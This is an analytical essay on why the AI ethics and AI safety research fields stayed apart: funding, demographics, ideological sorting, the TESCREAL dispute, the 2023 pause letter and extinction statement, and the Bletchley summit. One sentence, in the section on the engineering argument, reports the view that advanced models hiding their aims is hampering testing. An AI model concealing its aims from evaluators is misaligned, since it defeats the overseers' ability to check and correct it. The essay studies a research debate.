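Safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding peer review. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The AI professor David Krueger collected other reasons in 2023. Researchers outside universities told him they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, were too busy, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason especially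 hinders bridging, because people who feel this way will not look for readers in another field.

Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that moving fast has left the field with weaker scrutiny and less trust from outsiders. For example, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with the established conferences.

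For a junior ethics researcher, moving into AI safety can bring a mentor, more computing power and a much better salary. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. But she may spend six months on a preprint or forum post that a university hiring committee will ignore. If she joins an AI company, she may also lose the trust of colleagues and donors who regard such companies as the problem, and she might not be free to publish what she finds. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

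A junior safety researcher who moves the other way gains reviewers from outside her circle and access to people who know how institutions use AI. But interviewing welfare claimants and the officials who handle their cases can take a year, by which time the agency may have replaced the model. If she expects dangerous AI within a few years, that is a long time to spend on one study. Leclerc argues that Open Philanthropy gives no extra credit for serious work on fairness, so the study may not help her next grant application either.

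These incentives do influence what people study. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024 why academics in natural language processing were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But the move was easy for those academics because they could keep studying language models and publishing at the same conferences, whereas an ethics researcher might have to change her methods, audience and employer.

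### How safety researchers built their own institutions

*Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, gives the most detailed account of AI safety as a separate community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that the team began in 2022 by examining the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, a method that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls ethnography.

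Ahmed and her colleagues identify four activities that keep the community going. The first is community-building, through which a computer science student might join a campus group, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and get advice on finding a job in the field. The second is forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The third is research, much of which members share on forums without formal review. The fourth is prize competitions, which offer outsiders money to work on the community's questions.

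Each activity supports the others. A forecast that powerful AI is close makes the work seem urgent, which attracts recruits and justifies publishing quickly. The recruits write the next papers and enter the next competitions. Someone can learn the subject, publish and find a job this way without needing the approval of an ethics researcher. Ahmed noticed that most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Few would have encountered the social sciences that AI ethics draws on.

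The study started from the grants of a donor committed to effective altruism, so it naturally found people connected to effective altruism and may have missed safety researchers in ordinary computer science departments. Its observations show how the community works, but not how much each activity contributes to the community's isolation. The study also came from a setting critical of the field. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute, according to her Princeton CITP biography, and the paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) writes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's introduction argued that a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. These limits don't make the description wrong, and safety researchers quoted in Transformer describe the same close ties.

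A bigger problem is that nobody seems to have studied AI ethics in the same way, though it also has influential funders, accepted reading lists and well-connected mentors. Without a comparable study, it is impossible to say whether safety researchers are unusually closed or have simply had more attention from ethnographers.

### Has anyone paid the fields to work together?

If funding kept the fields apart, it should also be able to bring them together. Safety donors have shown they can attract outsiders. Tsimerman's institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites them to choose an open problem whose language "already feels like home". It directs them to MATS for training and to Coefficient Giving, among others, for grants. Mathematicians can accept this offer without giving up their standards of proof. An equivalent offer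 to ethics researchers would have to let them bring their own questions, which is harder for a donor that chooses its research areas by starting from particular catastrophes.

Some funders have paid for work that partly crosses the divide. Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million in 2026 for work on AI's risks and benefits for people in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Applications closed only in August, so there are few results to judge. Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and campaigners, but that grant is also recent. One ethics funder, Omidyar Network, had already shown some interest in severe risks when it announced the 2023 pledge and wrote of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

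The older grants produced lasting results but no partnership between the fields. The Stanford award helped produce a training method that researchers still use, but they developed it further within general machine learning. The Future of Life Institute's grants to IASEAI pay for a conference that researchers from both fields attend, though most still present separate work. Both funders got roughly what they had asked for, and neither had required the two fields to do research together.

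A proper test would be a programme that required leaders from both fields, funded them for several years, and then ended the funding to see who kept collaborating. No large programme of this kind appears to exist. Its absence is hard to interpret, because donors may never have offered the money or may have seen too few researchers who wanted it.

### Did the money follow an existing split?

The order of events suggests that funders did not create the division. Campos and Schiff trace organised work on AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. A small group of private donors funded it. Large sums came only in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy began its AI risk programme the following year. Meanwhile, AI ethics was growing out of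 older work on the ethics of computing, engineering and robots. The groups already had different ideas when the large donors arrived, and the donors supported the ones they agreed with.

Their support made the separation easier to maintain. Early safety donors could not use university courses or qualifications to identify good researchers, because there were none in the subject, so they paid for online courses, forums and training programmes instead. These filled a gap, but they also meant that the growing field had less need of universities, where its members might have met ethics researchers. People now move between the donors and the organisations they support. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired former staff of both Coefficient Giving and Longview. These people know the field well, but they are likely to recognise good work most easily when it resembles their own.

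Separate careers cannot explain all of the distance between the fields, however. Even the safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's network, who publish at peer-reviewed conferences, worked mainly with people from their own field. Different publishing habits may explain why an independent safety researcher never meets anyone from FAccT, but they do not explain well why two university researchers who submit papers to the same conference rarely work together.

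Researchers could match grant records to co-authorship over time to test whether funding divided the fields or followed an existing division. If people wrote fewer papers with the other field after their first large safety or ethics grant, the money probably changed their behaviour. If they already had few co-authors from the other field, funders were mostly choosing among people who already worked within one field.

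## What part did identity, demographics and status play?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety may also stay apart because they distrust each other. Critics in AI ethics often describe AI safety as a club of privileged men, and some people in AI safety regard AI ethics as a political faction. If researchers choose whom to listen to based on these impressions, clearer definitions and joint grants will not help much.

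### Who works in each field

Nobody seems to have surveyed both fields with the same questions, so the available figures come from different years and different kinds of people. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared 381 papers from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES with 14,179 papers from ten large computer science conferences. An estimated 52% of authors at the ethics conferences were white, compared with 37% at the others, and about 3% were Black at both.

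Part of the racial difference is geographical. Authors in the United States accounted for 74% of authorships at the ethics conferences and 42% at the computer science conferences, while authors in China accounted for 19% at the computer science conferences and almost none at FAccT and AIES. The race and gender figures are rough because Acuna and Liang used a program that guesses both from names, and many Black and white Americans have the same names. They found a wider range of disciplines at the ethics conferences, but 70% of the authors there worked mainly in computer science or AI, and about 1% in sociology.

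The best demographic figures for AI safety are on gender. In a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, advertised on two online forums, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Newcomers are more evenly balanced. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women made up 31% of the applicants to its summer 2026 training programme who stated their gender, up from 24% three cohorts earlier. But the share of women among applicants who met the mentors' standard has not yet risen. It was 30% in the earlier cohort and 28% in 2026.

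| Group | Sample | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at FAccT and AIES, 2018–20 | 381 papers | 67.6% |
| Authors at ten computer science conferences, 2018–20 | 14,179 papers | 78.8% |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 people | almost 90% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 1,373 people | 66.9% |
| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard, summer 2026 | 107 people | 71.0% |

Both fields draw on a profession with few senior women. *Voices of Her* (2023) reports that women make up 18% of AI scholars with more than 100 citations.

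There are no good figures on race in AI safety, and MATS's own data has too many gaps to provide them. The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey of 2,078 people in effective altruism, a movement many safety researchers come from. Three-quarters of respondents were white. Figures by country are no better. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page attributes 21% of safety articles to the United States and 12% to China, but Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* explains that the count uses a broad definition of safety that includes bias, so it mixes the two fields.

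About 55% of the alignment researchers in the 2024 survey called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four of them called themselves conservative. In the effective altruism survey, 70% of respondents leaned left and under 5% leaned right. No comparable survey of the AI ethics field exists, but few people would expect it to be conservative. So the quarrel is probably not between left and right in the usual sense.

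### Can demographics alone explain the separation?

AI researchers tend to write papers with people of their own gender, as *Voices of Her* also reports. This could keep two fields apart if one had a much higher share of men, but a simple calculation shows that the effect would be small.

Suppose the fields are equally large, and that women make up a third of AI ethics and a tenth of AI safety. Suppose also that people choose co-authors at random from their own gender. Of all the men, 42.6% then work in ethics and 57.4% in safety, so 51.1% of the ties between men join people from the same field (0.426² + 0.574²). Among women the figure is 64.5%. The average, weighted by the number of men and women, is 54%, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of actual ties were within the same field.

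So even complete segregation by gender would explain very little of the gap. Differences in nationality, schooling or class might add something, but nobody has the data to check. Demographics could also contribute indirectly, by affecting whom people trust.

Critics in AI ethics argue, in Bristow and colleagues' summary, that a group made up mostly of highly educated, well-off, secular white men cannot represent humanity, however impartial it tries to be, because its members will overlook problems they have never faced. The argument resembles standpoint theory, the idea in feminist philosophy that a person's position in society affects what they can notice. A benefits claimant, for instance, may know things about an automated fraud detector that its designers don't.

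The argument that a narrow membership disqualifies AI safety from speaking for others also applies, though less strongly, to AI ethics. For *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young and colleagues, 2023), the lead author interviewed and surveyed scholars of colour at FAccT, AIES and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. These scholars had written much of the field's most influential work but were still under-represented, and others tended to mistake their identity for their expertise. On one panel, the moderator put questions about race only to the panellists of colour, whatever they had studied. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) examined 128 FAccT papers about human participants and found that 84% had used only people from Western countries.

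### How opinions harden into camps

Bristow and colleagues give a more detailed account of how identity divides people. They borrow the term "ideological sorting" from political science. It means that people's opinions on separate questions increasingly go together, so you can predict the rest from one.

A person can believe both that AI could escape human control and that AI companies already have too much power. In an unsorted community, many people would hold both views, and they could explain each group to the other. As sorting proceeds, the first belief comes to mark someone as belonging to AI safety and the second as belonging to AI ethics, so a person who holds both looks unreliable to each side. She may pick a camp or stop talking about one of the subjects, and either choice makes the camps look more uniform than they are.

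This removes the people whom Bristow and colleagues call surprising validators, who are persuasive because they speak against their own side's habits. An ethics researcher who says a recent advance in AI is real will persuade colleagues who would ignore the same statement from a safety researcher. A safety researcher can have the same effect by objecting when colleagues dismiss harms short of extinction. Without such people, those with doubts may each think they are the only one.

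An episode at FAccT shows how public and private opinion can differ. At the 2025 conference's town hall meeting, someone raised concerns about corporate funding and received a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, attended the meeting and were also running an anonymous online poll in which 128 members of the community voted on 59 short statements. The applause made the matter look settled, but the poll showed no consensus on how much corporate money or presence was acceptable.

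The poll also provides some evidence against the idea that AI ethics defines itself by opposing AI safety. None of its 59 statements mentions AI safety, even though participants wrote many of them by completing phrases such as "FAccT is not…", which gave them an obvious opportunity to name a rival. The evidence is weak because six people wrote the first 33 statements and most concerned how to run a conference. Still, it suggests that the feud matters more to a few prominent people than to the membership.

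It is hard to say how far the sorting has gone. Half the regular authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used both fields' vocabulary, so people who draw on both fields have not disappeared, although using a word in a paper is easier than defending it in public. Bristow and colleagues evidently thought taking part was socially risky. Because the topic was sensitive, they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts.

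### The ethics side's grievances

The best-known grievance concerns Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the ethical AI team. In 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google ended her employment immediately. The company said she had resigned, but Gebru said she was fired. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

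Google's managers, not AI safety researchers, made these decisions, but ethics researchers have a reason to connect them with AI safety. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that companies have punished people for criticising existing products and now invest in safety, or at least profess to care about it. To someone who lost a job this way, concern about future machines can look like the kind of criticism companies are willing to fund. That is a fair reason to distrust a company's motives, but it is weak evidence about a particular safety researcher's motives.

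Ethics researchers also complain that safety advocates have ignored their expertise and called their concerns "pet issues", and that some have gloated about the press coverage their own ideas receive. They see safety advocates as rivals who are better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Some safety advocates deny that they have more resources than the ethics side, but the philanthropic figures support the ethics researchers' view.

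### The safety side's grievances and the TESCREAL charge

Safety researchers complain that critics ridicule their arguments instead of answering them. Bristow and colleagues collected examples of critics calling concern about catastrophe a fetish, a fixation or a pseudo-religion, and dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect". Häggström also cites Meredith Whittaker's description of existential risk as a "ghost story". Some safety researchers also say they have suffered socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith, and ethics researchers say the same about themselves.

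*The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in 2024, made the most sweeping attack. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the first four look forward to technology that transforms human beings or takes them into space, and rationalism is the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking.

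Gebru and Torres observe that many AI companies treat artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, as an obvious goal. They trace that goal through the seven movements back to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build such machines, that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. They also argue that engineers should build systems for specific tasks, which they can check, because a system meant to do anything has no defined purpose to test it against.

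In a podcast that Häggström discusses, Torres extended the charge to safety researchers who want to slow AI down. Torres predicted that they will join the race to superintelligence once they believe the technical problem of control is solved. Häggström finds some support for this in the behaviour of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who have endorsed warnings about extinction while racing to build more powerful systems.

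Safety researchers have replied that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Bristow and colleagues note that the critics admit they do not know how many AI developers hold these views. Bristow and colleagues also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a particular conception of it, such as an egalitarian theory. One can reject a conception of AI safety in which machines lead humanity to the stars and still accept the concept itself.

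Häggström is much harsher and accuses Gebru and Torres of deception. His main example is a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that being replaced by a more intelligent machine was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but Gebru and Torres cut that part. The omission makes Hinton seem indifferent to the harms their readers care about most.

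The historical argument has a more basic weakness, because an idea's origins do not show that it is false. People who audit algorithms for racial bias rely on the statistics of correlation that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed. Origins are more relevant to trust. If a small group proposes to choose the values of a very powerful machine, other people may reasonably want to know how the group's members regard disabled people or poorer countries. But finding out requires evidence about the people now in the field.

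The engineering argument doesn't depend on this history, and many safety researchers would agree with much of the argument. Häggström himself writes that models' ability to hide their aims is becoming a serious obstacle to testing the most advanced systems. He concludes that researchers must solve the problem of control, whereas Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should build such systems. The two sides could usefully debate this, but few safety researchers will start that debate with someone who has linked them to eugenics.

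### Does the hostility run one way?

Häggström expected to describe a symmetrical quarrel but decided it wasn't symmetrical. He found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He found little from the safety side beyond an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. The safety researchers he talks to seldom object to ethics researchers' work, only to their insistence that talk of existential risk is harmful and should stop.

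Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of papers is consistent with this, since confrontation was more common in the ethics literature. But Häggström is reporting an impression, and he says his sympathies are with the safety side. Bristow and colleagues also describe a common safety view that working only on present harms may be like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. An ethics researcher could hardly take that as respect, even though the person saying it isn't telling anyone to be silent.

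A different reading is that the weaker party has more reason to confront the stronger one. A field with richer donors and the attention of governments doesn't need to ask its rival to step aside. It can ignore the other field, whose members then have no hostile statements to quote. This fits many of the ethics side's complaints, which are more about neglect than abuse. It fits the papers less well, because ethics papers are even more likely than safety papers to leave out the other field. AI ethics also isn't the weaker party everywhere. At FAccT, or in many university departments, a researcher who worries about extinction is the outsider. If weaker parties are more confrontational, safety researchers in those places should be more combative than their ethics colleagues, but nobody has checked whether they are.

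The disagreement about facts might be enough to make more of the open attacks come from AI ethics, even if everyone were equally polite and equally powerful. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can still accept that a hiring tool discriminates, so she has no reason to call research on hiring tools worthless, only less urgent. But someone who believes that the extinction risk is imaginary must conclude that much of AI safety studies a problem that doesn't exist, and that its funding and publicity are wasted.

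### Is "distraction" a complaint about status?

Some people on the safety side think the distraction argument is really about status. They ask why anyone would make it, since nobody complains that discussing surgical errors distracts from hospital infections. News about one is likely to increase interest in the other, because both concern hospital safety. By the same logic, they argue, alarm about future AI should help people who want to hold companies accountable for present AI.

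The complaint that one cause distracts from another makes more sense when the two have rival spokespeople. "Longer prison sentences are a distraction from rehabilitation" sounds natural because the people who favour one usually oppose those who favour the other. Even if the budgets of both AI fields grow, their spokespeople still compete to be the first people a minister calls. When a government acts on existential risk, it implies that people such as Yudkowsky were right and people such as Gebru were wrong. Journalists and officials will then give more weight to whatever else Yudkowsky says and less to whatever else Gebru says, including about bias.

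This explains why the quarrel could be bitter even if money were plentiful. It also suggests that safety advocates could ease the quarrel by no longer ranking their concern above everyone else's and by showing that people of many political views share it.

A simpler explanation is that many critics sincerely regard superintelligence as more or less imaginary, and talk of it as a distraction from real harms. The theory's defenders answer that critics who merely disbelieved would normally be kinder to people who were at least worried about AI, and would try to direct their energy towards the real problems. The harsh tone, they say, shows that something besides disbelief is involved. But critics would also be harsh if they thought that fear of superintelligence was making those harms worse, and some do think it has helped AI companies to grow.

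Bristow and colleagues list the status theory itself among the ethics side's grievances. When researchers say their work is being ignored, they hear that they are only worried about their standing, and this seems to them like being ignored again.

### The trouble with explaining opponents by their psychology

Häggström offers three psychological explanations for why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk, and calls them the most speculative part of his essay. First, speakers on AI ethics often begin by joking that they won't discuss the *Terminator* films, and after enough repetitions they may come to believe that the whole subject is silly. Second, he thinks that many ethics researchers' ideology leads them to see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and that a disaster that kills everyone alike doesn't fit this view, so they accept even weak evidence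 against the risk. Third, he puts some of the blame on his own side. He argues that safety advocates have made the danger sound remote by appealing to people thousands or millions of years from now, when they could have said that it threatens everyone now alive.

The third suggestion is the most useful, because safety advocates can act on it and see whether critics respond. The other two depend on his belief that ethics researchers lack good arguments. He says they rarely explain why they consider existential risk negligible, and that the explanations they do give do not hold up. His example is a debate he took part in. But some critics have given substantial reasons. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, object to assigning probabilities to unprecedented events. Researchers may also keep their reasons short because they think the burden of proof lies with the people predicting disaster.

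Ethics researchers can use the same method against people who worry about extinction. They say that rich and powerful people worry about it because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. They could add that people who discuss forecasts of doom with their friends every day will come to find such forecasts normal. These explanations are about as plausible as Häggström's. Each could be true, but none would help establish whether AI is likely to escape human control. They are also very hard to refute, because anyone who believes one can treat the other side's silence as a lack of arguments and its arguments as excuses.

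In the abstract of the version in a 2026 book, Häggström attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings. This diagnosis is more hopeful because misunderstandings are easier to correct than motives.

### How could anyone test the status explanation?

An experiment would be the most direct test. Researchers could show people in both fields the same statement, for example that nobody can yet test general-purpose AI adequately, and attribute it at random to Gebru, to Yudkowsky or to nobody. If only substance mattered, people would respond the same way whatever the attribution. The statement would need evidence that readers could check, because it is reasonable to doubt an unsupported claim from someone you consider unreliable. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on either field.

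People who choose allies because of their beliefs, rather than for status or out of loyalty to a camp, should also change allies depending on the question. Häggström describes a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist he counts as an AI ethicist, argued that it does not, alongside Yann LeCun, whom he counts as an accelerationist, someone who fears that regulation will hold AI back. On regulation, Häggström would expect ethics and safety researchers to unite against the accelerationists. This change of allies is consistent with people acting on their beliefs, but the example is only suggestive because debate organisers choose speakers who disagree on the motion.

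Rivalry is also a poor explanation for why most papers in both fields never mention the other, since people competing for rank usually keep an eye on their competitors. Status probably explains the bitterness of a few public figures, and the reluctance of people in between to speak up, better than it explains the indifference of everyone else.

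## Did the 2023 fight over extinction risk cause the split or harden it?

In 2023 the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety reached newspapers, parliaments and prime ministers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eight months, safety advocates issued two widely reported warnings, ethics researchers attacked both, and Britain held an international summit on the most advanced AI systems. If these events caused the split, researchers from the two fields should have worked together more before that spring than after it.

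### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter mixed the concerns of both fields. It asked whether machines should spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build minds that might one day replace them. It also called for independent audits, legal liability for harm from AI, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content.

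By 29 March, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the open letter calling for a pause on AI development (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). The total later passed 31,000. A few early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

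The genuine signatories came from more than one camp. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent names includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but also Danielle Allen, who directed Harvard's centre for ethics, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Häggström also signed, as did Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had co-written an early bridging paper.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of the signatories and described the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, abusive conditions for the workers who label training data, and the small, homogeneous group of people who design systems for the whole world. Thirty-seven people can't represent more than 30,000 signatories, but these worries would have been quite ordinary at FAccT.

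Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote listed twelve works as evidence that AI could pose profound risks, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper behind Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. On 31 March the paper's listed authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds had overshadowed those recommendations. In a longer extract posted by Axbom (2023), they added that they would expect such a letter from a longtermist organisation and were dismayed that so many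 computing professionals had signed it.

The two sides thus shared some remedies but disagreed about what caused the problem. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, blames the people and corporations that deploy automated systems and recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

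Another disputed citation in the letter matters more for bridging. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued that present-day AI could make other existential risks worse, and they offered this as a bridge between the two subjects. Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected to the letter's use of the paper. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and that important risks short of extinction never got "Hollywood-level attention".

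Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation meant only that the researchers supported one sentence, and that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. By that standard the footnote was fair, because both papers describe serious risks. But it still put the researchers' names under demands they had not agreed to, in a campaign by an organisation whose major donors included the Musk Foundation.

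### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second warning, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the center wrote that experts found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks, and that a brief statement would show how many shared those concerns.

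The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories. Meta's leaders had not signed. None of the three chief executives appears among the pause letter's prominent signatories. A pause would have interrupted their companies' work, whereas the extinction statement did not commit them to any particular action.

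The press release also called addressing the harms people already feel crucial, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But the sentence that everyone signed mentions no present harm from AI, so an ethics researcher who wanted to warn about both present harms and extinction had no statement to sign.

A reply appeared the next day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and compares AI with the pandemic, which was still under way, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine, and climate change. It also argues that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

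This is awkward for anyone who thinks current models could cause extinction. A signatory who expected the danger to come from later systems could consistently want research and regulation first. But a company head who was racing to build those later systems would face the same difficulty once they arrived.

### *Nature* enters the argument

In late June a *Nature* editorial sided with the critics and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

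In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks in order to miss very few real ones. Price took a rough standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or one accident in roughly 12 million flights. He rounded this to one in 10 million and treated it as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. He argued that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have been that sure the danger was imaginary, especially when leading scientists in the field thought otherwise.

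The comparison is loose, since it's unclear what would count as one "flight" of advanced AI. Price, a philosopher, was also hardly neutral, since he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and signed the pause letter. His argument does show that the editors needed much better evidence to dismiss the risk. It is less effective against their complaint about companies and regulation, because talk about a real danger can still do political damage.

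### Did the warnings serve the companies?

One version of the suspicion about companies is that warnings about extinction risk help them escape regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in Scientific American, where they accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators. They also called the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave President Biden in the summer of 2023 "toothless".

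In the other version, the companies want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* cites a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the American government license trusted developers. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival company Stability AI and had signed the pause letter, called such licences "a kinda moat".

A company could welcome licences for powerful future models, which few competitors could obtain, while resisting liability for the products it already sells. Showing that any company followed this strategy would require comparing its public warnings with its private lobbying on particular bills. Altman's signature on a sentence about extinction is not enough evidence, because he could also have signed out of sincere fear.

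AI companies also took different positions on extinction risk. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, described debates about extinction as an absurd use of the public's time. In November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Clegg was making the distraction argument, even though ethics researchers had often criticised Meta for present harms. Executives could use either side's position, so whether an argument suits a company is a poor guide to whether it is true.

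Ethics researchers had long suspected that the industry preferred discussing future machines to answering for existing products. After the heads of three leading laboratories endorsed the safety field's central claim in 2023, it became harder to criticise their companies without also seeming to attack safety researchers, many of whom had no stake in those companies.

### Who chose the agenda at Bletchley?

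Researchers can disagree about priorities for years, but a government hosting a two-day summit must decide what to discuss and whom to invite. For its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain chose "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities.

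On 30 October 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called the upcoming AI Safety Summit "a missed opportunity" in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) reports that the signatories included human rights groups, trade union bodies and academics. They objected that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations helped shape the rules. They also called the summit a "closed-door event" that focused too much on remote existential risks, in a passage quoted by UNI Global Union. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, which helped coordinate the letter, pointed out that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nonetheless describes the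 discussion as broad and inclusive.

The programme gives the critics some support. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had said they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or lost jobs, but thought existing international talks and national laws were better places to deal with them. That is reasonable for harms that a national court can stop, but it leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because unions and human rights groups had also wanted a say in the rules for the most advanced models.

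Other governments made different choices that autumn. Two days before the summit, Biden issued an executive order with provisions on bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In the European Parliament, some members who doubted the pause letter's warnings about extinction had written their own letter, which may have sped up work on the EU's AI Act. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes that policymakers at the 2025 summit in Paris moved away from existential risk, which had been on the agenda at Bletchley.

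### The distraction argument as a causal claim

Most people who called existential risk a distraction in 2023 asserted it without argument. Joy Buolamwini, who led the "Gender Shades" audit, was more precise that October, warning that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. The full argument is that warnings about extinction attract attention, people and institutions have a limited amount of it, and so present harms get less attention, money or regulation than they would have without the warnings.

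Limited attention doesn't guarantee this result. Concern about extinction might take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, as Richards and colleagues worried it would. Alarm about one danger from AI could also make people more interested in the others. Safety researchers tended to reject the choice between the two kinds of harm, as Brauner and Chan did in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), which defends discussing both.

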